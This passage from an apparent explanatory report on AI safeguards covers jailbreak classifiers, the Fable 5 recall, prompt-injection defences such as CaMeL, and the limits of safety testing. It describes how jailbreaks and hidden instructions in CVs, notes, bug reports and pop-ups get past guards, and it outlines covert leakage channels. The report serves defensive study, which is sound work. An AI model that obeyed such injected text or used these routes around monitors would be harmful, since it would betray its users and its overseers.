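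The paper also gives a reason why a leaky guard can still be useful. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs good advice on nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer about any one step, which was the most successful tester's rate. The chance of getting detailed answers about ten steps is 0.6 percent (0.6¹⁰). The same arithmetic applies to the interlock, except that here the attacker needs every part to work. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The need for many answers would not protect against an expert attacker who needs help with only one step, or against a jailbreak that works on every step once it works at all.

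### A cheaper guard that reads the whole exchange

Attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting to them, and further testing found weaknesses in this one too. One was that each classifier read only its own side of the conversation, and an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question.

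The new classifier needed 50% more compute, so the researchers put a smaller one in front of it that checks all the traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of the total. In the final version, a linear probe does this first check. A probe multiplies the model's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. This adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. For one open model from Google, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

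Human testers tried to jailbreak each version into answering eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
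| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to that of the older guard. In 2025, the older guard added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model. If that figure still holds, the newest guard adds less than 1 percent.

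The cost clearly improved, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but there was about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none. The versions also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed between tests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the reward scheme found one for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the scheme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

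A jailbreak that gets past a guard may also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two successful jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and gave it a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. But the large difference between the two suggests that a better jailbreak might lower the score less, and the researchers expect attackers to find such methods.

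### When barriers fail together

Hansson insisted that barriers be independent, and their combined protection depends heavily on it. Suppose trained refusal, an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 1 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a type of request that nobody thought to put in the training data. These shared misses let 0.1 percent of all attacks through. The remaining misses coincide in less than one in a million attacks (0.009³), so the total is still about one in a thousand.

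| Share of misses with a common cause | Attacks that pass all three barriers |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Adding a fourth barrier that misses the same cases as the other three would leave the figure at about one in a thousand. Removing half of the shared misses would halve the figure.

Anthropic's barriers probably miss some of the same dangers. Both of the original classifiers learned from examples that a model wrote based on one constitution, so neither learned about dangers missing from the constitution or from those examples. The classifiers and the model they protect also come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same text.

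Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding each barrier in turn, using a sample of prompts from their human testers. Attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time on a model not trained to refuse and 14 percent on one that was. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The output classifier therefore missed a quarter of the attacks that got past the other barriers. A later barrier receives only the attacks that earlier ones missed, so its average performance on all attacks may not predict how well it will stop those.

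Barriers that work from different information seem to overlap less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activations, and classifiers, which read only the text. It compared how these guards ranked the same jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness. Two separate classifiers ranked the attempts more alike than the probe and a classifier did. Combining the two classifiers brought only a modest gain, while combining the probe with a classifier stopped substantially more attacks. The probe and classifier are still not fully independent, because the researchers trained the probe on scores from another Constitutional Classifier, whose mistakes it could have learned.

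Adding a second guard does not always add a layer of protection, either. In the final design it does not, because the classifier reads only what the probe passes on, and an attack that the probe misses never reaches it. If each missed 1 percent of attacks independently, about 2 percent would get through, compared with 0.01 percent if both read everything. The developers deal with this by making the probe flag inputs very readily. It passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, roughly a hundred times as much as the system finally refuses. The arrangement does save a great deal of money.

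Real miss rates can also be much higher than 1 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a similar two-stage monitor caught 94.8 percent of dangerous biology cases and 80.6 percent of dangerous cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult and borderline examples for this test, so the monitor should do better on ordinary misuse, but a skilled attacker will look for the difficult cases.

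### Whether the guard must match the model

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. A less capable guard will miss requests that only the model can interpret. Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters supports the same conclusion.

Some of Anthropic's results support this. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes from one family of models, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. But a guard can be much smaller than the model and still be useful. In one test for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, protected the far more capable Claude Opus 4. Testers needed 100 hours to find the only jailbreak that got Opus 4 to answer every question. The classifier had an easier task than the model because it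 only had to recognise a few dangerous subjects, not answer questions about them.

The probe is a single weighted sum, yet on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts it did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It can be this simple because it uses the protected model's own representation of the request. On this evidence, a guard needs access to a representation as good as the model's, but it doesn't have to be as large or as capable as the model. Because a probe relies on the model in this way, it may fail when the model doesn't represent a request as dangerous.

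More capable models are not automatically better protected against jailbreaks. Xander Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the summary of his talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Every leading model the institute tested had been jailbroken, but the time needed ranged from about ten minutes for some kinds of harmful content to five hours for biological misuse. Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to engineering effort.

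### Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Cybersecurity has been harder to guard than biology, partly because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Experts took six hours to develop the jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including agentic tasks over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration fault.

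The same document describes layers working as intended. Expert testers got GPT-5.5 itself to give dangerous help with biology, but a separate monitor flagged the serious cases and the final system blocked them.

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model at first solved 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, then none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the jailbreaks that had made Claude Opus 4 worse at science.

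The institute's testers had advantages that a criminal would lack. They could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the testers reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. This is more consistent with a persistent weakness in the method than with a few isolated mistakes.

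### The launch of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to a limited group of organisations that defend or maintain important software. Less than three months later Anthropic released a public model of the same class, a change of course that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) treated as the main news.

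On 9 June, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Classifiers on Fable 5 screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying the model's abilities into a rival product. When they flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the system notified the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

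Handing a request to a weaker model inconveniences the user less than refusing it, so the developer can set a wider safety margin. It also limits the harm, since misusing Opus 4.8 can do less damage. In Kletz's terms this is substitution, but it happens only after a guard has detected the danger. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the full model answers it.

Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a reward scheme and found no universal jailbreak. The UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic wrote at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

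### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted under its national security powers after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used this method to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

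Anthropic complied but objected. It said that probably no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

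The claim about perfect resistance served the company's interests, but others with less at stake in the dispute reached similar conclusions. Davies had reported jailbreaks of every leading model his institute tested, and OpenAI, a competitor, wrote the following month that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks.

The claim that the bypass was harmless rests mostly on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. If so, the researchers could have obtained everything the bypass gave them from other models.

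A government could still reasonably have worried. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only the guards kept the public from using what Anthropic itself called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. A flaw found within three days might have led to others, and a harmless first output would not show how serious the flaw was. This argument supports a quick investigation more clearly than it supports a recall, especially as the government's testers could examine the safeguards directly.

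### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The tradeoff was more false alarms during routine programming and debugging.

The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique. The repair resembles the one Wei and colleagues saw in Claude v1.3, where training had blocked role-play attacks but not others. A better measure of the guard would be how long skilled people need to find another way through.

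The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department that involved new guardrails and classifiers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic says testers from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they did, the government's own testers rated the original safeguards highly, which makes the recall harder to explain.

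Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before release. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The company's explanation of the episode depends on the safety margin. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups:

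- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of a security tester's work and also of a criminal's.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop everything in the first two groups. As a safety margin, they also stop much of the third and some of the fourth. Anthropic says that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only into this margin. If so, the margin worked as intended, like the extra strength that lets a bridge carry a lorry heavier than expected. But the company's position was awkward to defend in public, because it had blocked these requests out of caution and, when someone got one through, had to argue that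 the request had never been dangerous.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to say how serious the bypass was. Anthropic therefore drafted a scale of Cyber Jailbreak Severity with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (none) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

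- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the level above the calculated one, for instance if the jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, but they can't lower it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would have been CJS-0 or close to it.

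Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

Measuring against other tools makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but is less suitable for judging whether a model is safe to release. If several companies release equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can get from the others, so it scores low even though the total danger has grown. The answer to Kletz's question, how much harm is possible if every guard fails, doesn't depend on what other tools are available. The scale is still an early draft, and a company whose product had just been recalled led the work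 on it.

### Loosening the biology blocks

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. It accepted this because it believed the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and because a wide safety margin let it release the model without waiting for a more precise classifier.

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the margin by retraining the classifier. Its staff had consulted experts and rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

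A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but this lets more attacks through. Training a classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through. Anthropic says it did the second, and that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives a figure for false alarms but not for missed attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

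Some requests will stay ambiguous however good the classifier becomes, because a security tester's request for an exploit can match a criminal's word for word. The requests differ in who is asking and with what permission, which the text cannot reliably show. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later model that still sends many flagged biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models, though researchers and security teams can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI runs similar programmes. These programmes depend on checking who is asking, as do the removable modules that a company switches on for approved customers.

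## Limiting what a deceived AI agent can do

Designers can protect an AI agent from prompt injection by building the surrounding system so that text from untrusted sources cannot trigger a harmful action. Unlike classifiers and trained refusal, this protection does not depend on recognising the attack. Designers have come closer to removing this hazard from language-model products than any other, and they have done so without changing the model.

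### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website builds a command by filling in the blank in "find the customer called ___" with whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types a name followed by a second command, the database may run both, because it treats the visitor's data as an instruction.

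Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never interprets that text as a command, so nobody has to spot malicious names.

A language model does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Developers can mark the CV as data or train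 the model to ignore instructions inside it. Both make the attack harder, but neither makes the model enforce the separation, so David C thinks there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. If designers can't stop a model from being confused, they have to limit what it can do when it is. David C wants ordinary software to constrain the system's actions, and he passes on the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers should then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. If the remaining risk is still too high, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice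 for the job.

SQL injection took a long time to fade. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few had protected them. David C fears that companies adding language models to their products will repeat this pattern. In June 2026, a researcher from OWASP, a software-security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

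### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presented one of the first major designs of this kind, called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability here is a tag that controls how the system may use a piece of data, not something a model is able to do. CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed giving the tools to one model and the untrusted text to another.

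Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the material that the tools will fetch. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the language Python, that says which tools to use and in what order.
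2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text. This model has no tools, and it returns only the kind of value the program asked for, such as an email address. The privileged model never sees the text or the value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
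5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a rule written for that tool. The rule takes account of the tags and either allows the action or refuses it.

Systems of this kind combine tags cautiously. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and only people allowed to read all the inputs may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

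In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

| Step in the program | What the tags record |
|---|---|
| Read the meeting notes | Others can edit the notes, so they are untrusted |
| Quarantined model finds Bob's address in the notes | The address is untrusted, like the notes |
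| Quarantined model finds the document's name in the notes | The name is untrusted, like the notes |
| Fetch the document from the user's files | Only certain people may read it |
| Send the document to the address | The interpreter applies the rule for sending |

Suppose someone has hidden a line in the notes that gives a false address for Bob. The privileged model never reads the line, so the plan stays the same. But the quarantined model does read it, and may well return the false address as Bob's. In Willison's original design, the document would then go to the attacker, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL can prevent this with a rule that a document may go only to an address the user already trusts or to someone allowed to read it. The false address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

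The interpreter's rule depends on where the address came from, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the hidden line. That is a great advantage over a classifier, but the rule will also make some harmless tasks stop and wait for approval, for example when the address really is Bob's but is new to the system.

In safety engineering terms, CaMeL uses both elimination and guards. The model that reads strangers' text has no tools, which eliminates its power to act. The system as a whole can still send email, so rules act as guards by checking each message. These rules resemble an interlock made of ordinary code. An engineer can read them line by line and test them, which nobody can yet do with a trained refusal.

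### Results on AgentDojo

Such systems are usually tested on *AgentDojo*, a simulated office with 629 security tests and 97 tasks, such as managing email, using online banking and booking travel. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL originally completed 67 percent of the tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict designs of this type have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent compared with an undefended agent.

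*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using AgentDojo's fixed attacks and adaptive attacks that a language model rewrote several times based on which versions had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models.

Results for other defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, show why the adaptive test matters. With no defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time.

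| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that screens what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that cleans what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tools, plus a model that looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

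PIGuard seemed to work perfectly until the attacks were rephrased. Ma and colleagues argue that rephrasing cannot defeat CaMeL if its rules are correct, because CaMeL tracks where data comes from and ignores how it is worded.

Newer models resist the fixed attacks well even without a defence. Only 0.3 percent of them succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that a recent model resisted every existing attack selected for the study, so the study generated new ones. These succeeded 17.5 percent of the time with no defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5 percent, but the agent then completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean the text an agent reads, attacks succeeded 7.5 percent of the time and the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks.

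These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 test cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance. But CaMeL completed 11 tasks and PromptArmor 36, a difference too large to put down to chance. On these figures, most people would choose PromptArmor. The argument for CaMeL is that PromptArmor's attack success rate applies only to the attacks in the test, and PIGuard's results show how quickly such a rate can change.

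Kolluri and colleagues also think it is unfair to strict designs to compare them with an agent that acts freely, as is usually done, because real products often ask a person to approve any action with consequences. A system that tracks data can skip this step whenever its rules show that an action is safe. In their tests, basic tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. An agent that also knew the rules and planned around them reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

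### Six patterns and what each forbids

Many products need something simpler than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
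|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not read the results of its actions. It only picks from a fixed list. | Influence the choice through the user's own message |
| Plan, then execute | Text the agent reads may not change the list of actions. | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | One document may not affect how the agent handles another. A separate model reads each. | Get the attacker's own document wrongly classified |
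| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted text, and the model that reads it may not use tools. | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted text may not change the program that the agent has written. | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The user's message may not remain in view when the model writes its final answer. | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

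In the map-reduce pattern, for example, an assistant that collects invoices sends each file to a separate model, which can only answer yes or no when asked if the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself, but it cannot make the assistant email the other files to a stranger. Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions in a user's own message. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply.

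Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining the patterns with least privilege, an older rule of computer security that gives a program only the access its job requires. Limiting permissions this way is an example of Kletz's advice to minimise. A booking assistant should have the same access to a calendar as its user and no more. To find a free afternoon, it needs the times of events but not their descriptions, where an attacker could hide instructions.

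An attacker who wants to steal information needs an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out, a combination Willison (2026) calls the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and he thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up. The calendar assistant that revealed a medical appointment had access to private events and an email tool, and a stranger's invitation would have supplied the untrusted text.

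A short list of permissions can still be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant limited to two commands, finding files and moving them. Hidden instructions could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. A designer has to consider what the permissions allow in combination, as engineers using the STPA method do for the parts of a machine.

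### Products that use these designs

Microsoft released a system called FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains it with the example of an assistant that handles bug reports for a software project and can read the project's files and post public comments. An attacker submits a report with a hidden instruction to open a file of secret keys and publish the contents. The model may be fooled and open the file, but FIDES labels the file as private, and from then on the framework blocks any public comment unless a person approves it.

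Developers have to attach the labels, and FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Forgetting a label therefore removes the protection without warning, which is the opposite of the safe-fail principle. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that bring the same approach to the company's coding assistant.

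OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a simpler measure, an optional setting that turns off or restricts tools an attacker could use to send data out. In Lockdown Mode, for example, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's explanation in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the setting does not stop hidden instructions from reaching the model, and connected apps with network access can still leak data unless an administrator disables them.

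At first only organisations could use Lockdown Mode, but according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, some personal accounts may now have it too. OpenAI says most users do not need it. Willison welcomed the setting because its limits do not depend on a model's judgement, but he also concluded that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Official guidance from David C refers developers to both CaMeL and the six patterns, and links its advice to ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard on baseline security for AI. However, the products offer the protection as an experiment or an option, so an agent has it only if someone turns it on.

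### What the guarantee leaves out

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text cannot change which actions the agent may take, their order, or the conditions for taking them. Data-flow security means that untrusted text cannot corrupt the information used in those actions. Splitting the work between two models guarantees control-flow integrity, provided the software has no faults, but does not guarantee data-flow security.

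Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and email a fixed address. Someone who has sent the user a calendar invitation cannot add a step or change the address, but a hidden instruction in the invitation could put any text in the email. If the boss acts on a false message, the attack has succeeded even though every action was permitted. CaMeL's tags help only if a rule restricts what may go into the body of an email, and a strict rule would block most useful messages.

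The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A rule for sending email can check the recipient, but a click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write a plan in advance with branches for whatever might appear, such as a pop-up asking about cookies. They then showed that an advertisement disguised as one of these pop-ups could lead the agent to click through to an attacker's website while still following its approved plan.

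The rules can also be wrong or incomplete. Every tool needs its own rule, and Tallam and Miller warn that a large company with hundreds of tools will end up with rules that overlap and contradict each other. CaMeL also applies its rules to one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident to have a ticket, which someone must resolve or escalate before the work ends. Checking single actions can't enforce that requirement. Their extension of CaMeL checks the whole plan before it starts and sends it back to the privileged model if any path breaks a rule.

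Information can leak even when every action obeys the rules. Tallam and Miller describe a program that leaks a secret number by fetching a harmless web page that many times. Anyone who can read the website's access log can count the visits. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's message, which may contain text copied from a malicious page, and does not check the agent's final reply. A summary could repeat a hidden instruction to forward a file, and the user might follow it.

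When the rules refuse an action, the system often asks a person to decide, and people who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading. Debenedetti and colleagues named this fatigue as one reason CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. One remedy is to ask less often. If an email lists ten jobs, Kolluri and colleagues' agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But that one answer matters much more, because a user who overlooks a hidden eleventh job approves it too.

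### Work that nobody can plan in advance

The protection comes from fixing the plan before the agent reads anything, so it suits tasks whose steps are known at the start. It works for "Pay the bill in this file", where the file supplies the amount and the recipient, but not for "Do everything on my to-do list", where the list determines the actions.

Open-ended requests are also the most vulnerable to attack. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the two more specific types of request. Users often want an agent so that they don't have to spell out each step, but a strict design protects them on open-ended tasks mainly by stopping the agent from doing them.

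FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its agent may read untrusted text and revise its plan, but the agent then needs approval for certain actions. Planning in advance is also possible for some work that looks unpredictable. Foerster and colleagues' screen-operating agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. That is a large loss, but smaller than one might expect from a planner that never sees the screen.

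Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded in 2025 that reliable protection for general-purpose agents was not achievable, and advised developers to build agents for particular jobs instead. Even then, the protection can make an agent much less useful. In their safest design for a programming assistant, the assistant sees code from outside sources only as a list of functions with names of at most 30 characters, so it cannot read the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) accepts that general-purpose agents must change their plans as they go, and argues that models will have to make some of the security decisions. This gives up part of the security guarantee, because an attacker can try to deceive those models too.

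### When the user is the attacker

These designs assume that the user is honest and that outside text may be malicious, so they do little to stop a user who wants to cause harm. If a user asks CaMeL how to make a nerve agent, the request comes from a trusted source and the model can answer without using a tool, so no rule about where data came from applies.

Limiting an agent's tools can still restrict what a malicious user does with it. A company's assistant cannot reveal other customers' records if it has no access to them, however the user words the request. But people who run their own agents choose the tools and rules, so a criminal who wants an agent to break into a network will give it whatever access it needs.

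## What evidence could show that a model is safe enough

After removing some hazards and guarding against others, a developer still has to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. The usual evidence is that the model behaved well in a set of tests, but simple arithmetic shows that there is a limit to what such tests can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of harmful requests, at random. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean result, testers can reject, with 95 percent confidence, every value of p that would have made such a result less than 5 percent likely. The boundary is where

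(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test may still fail on one in 100.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), better known as IEC 61508, is the international standard for electronic safety equipment. It has four levels, each with two targets. One target applies to protection needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other to equipment needed more often or all the time. The table also shows the evidence that would be required under the rule of three.

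| Level | Failures when needed, fewer than | Clean trials to show it | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Clean running time to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

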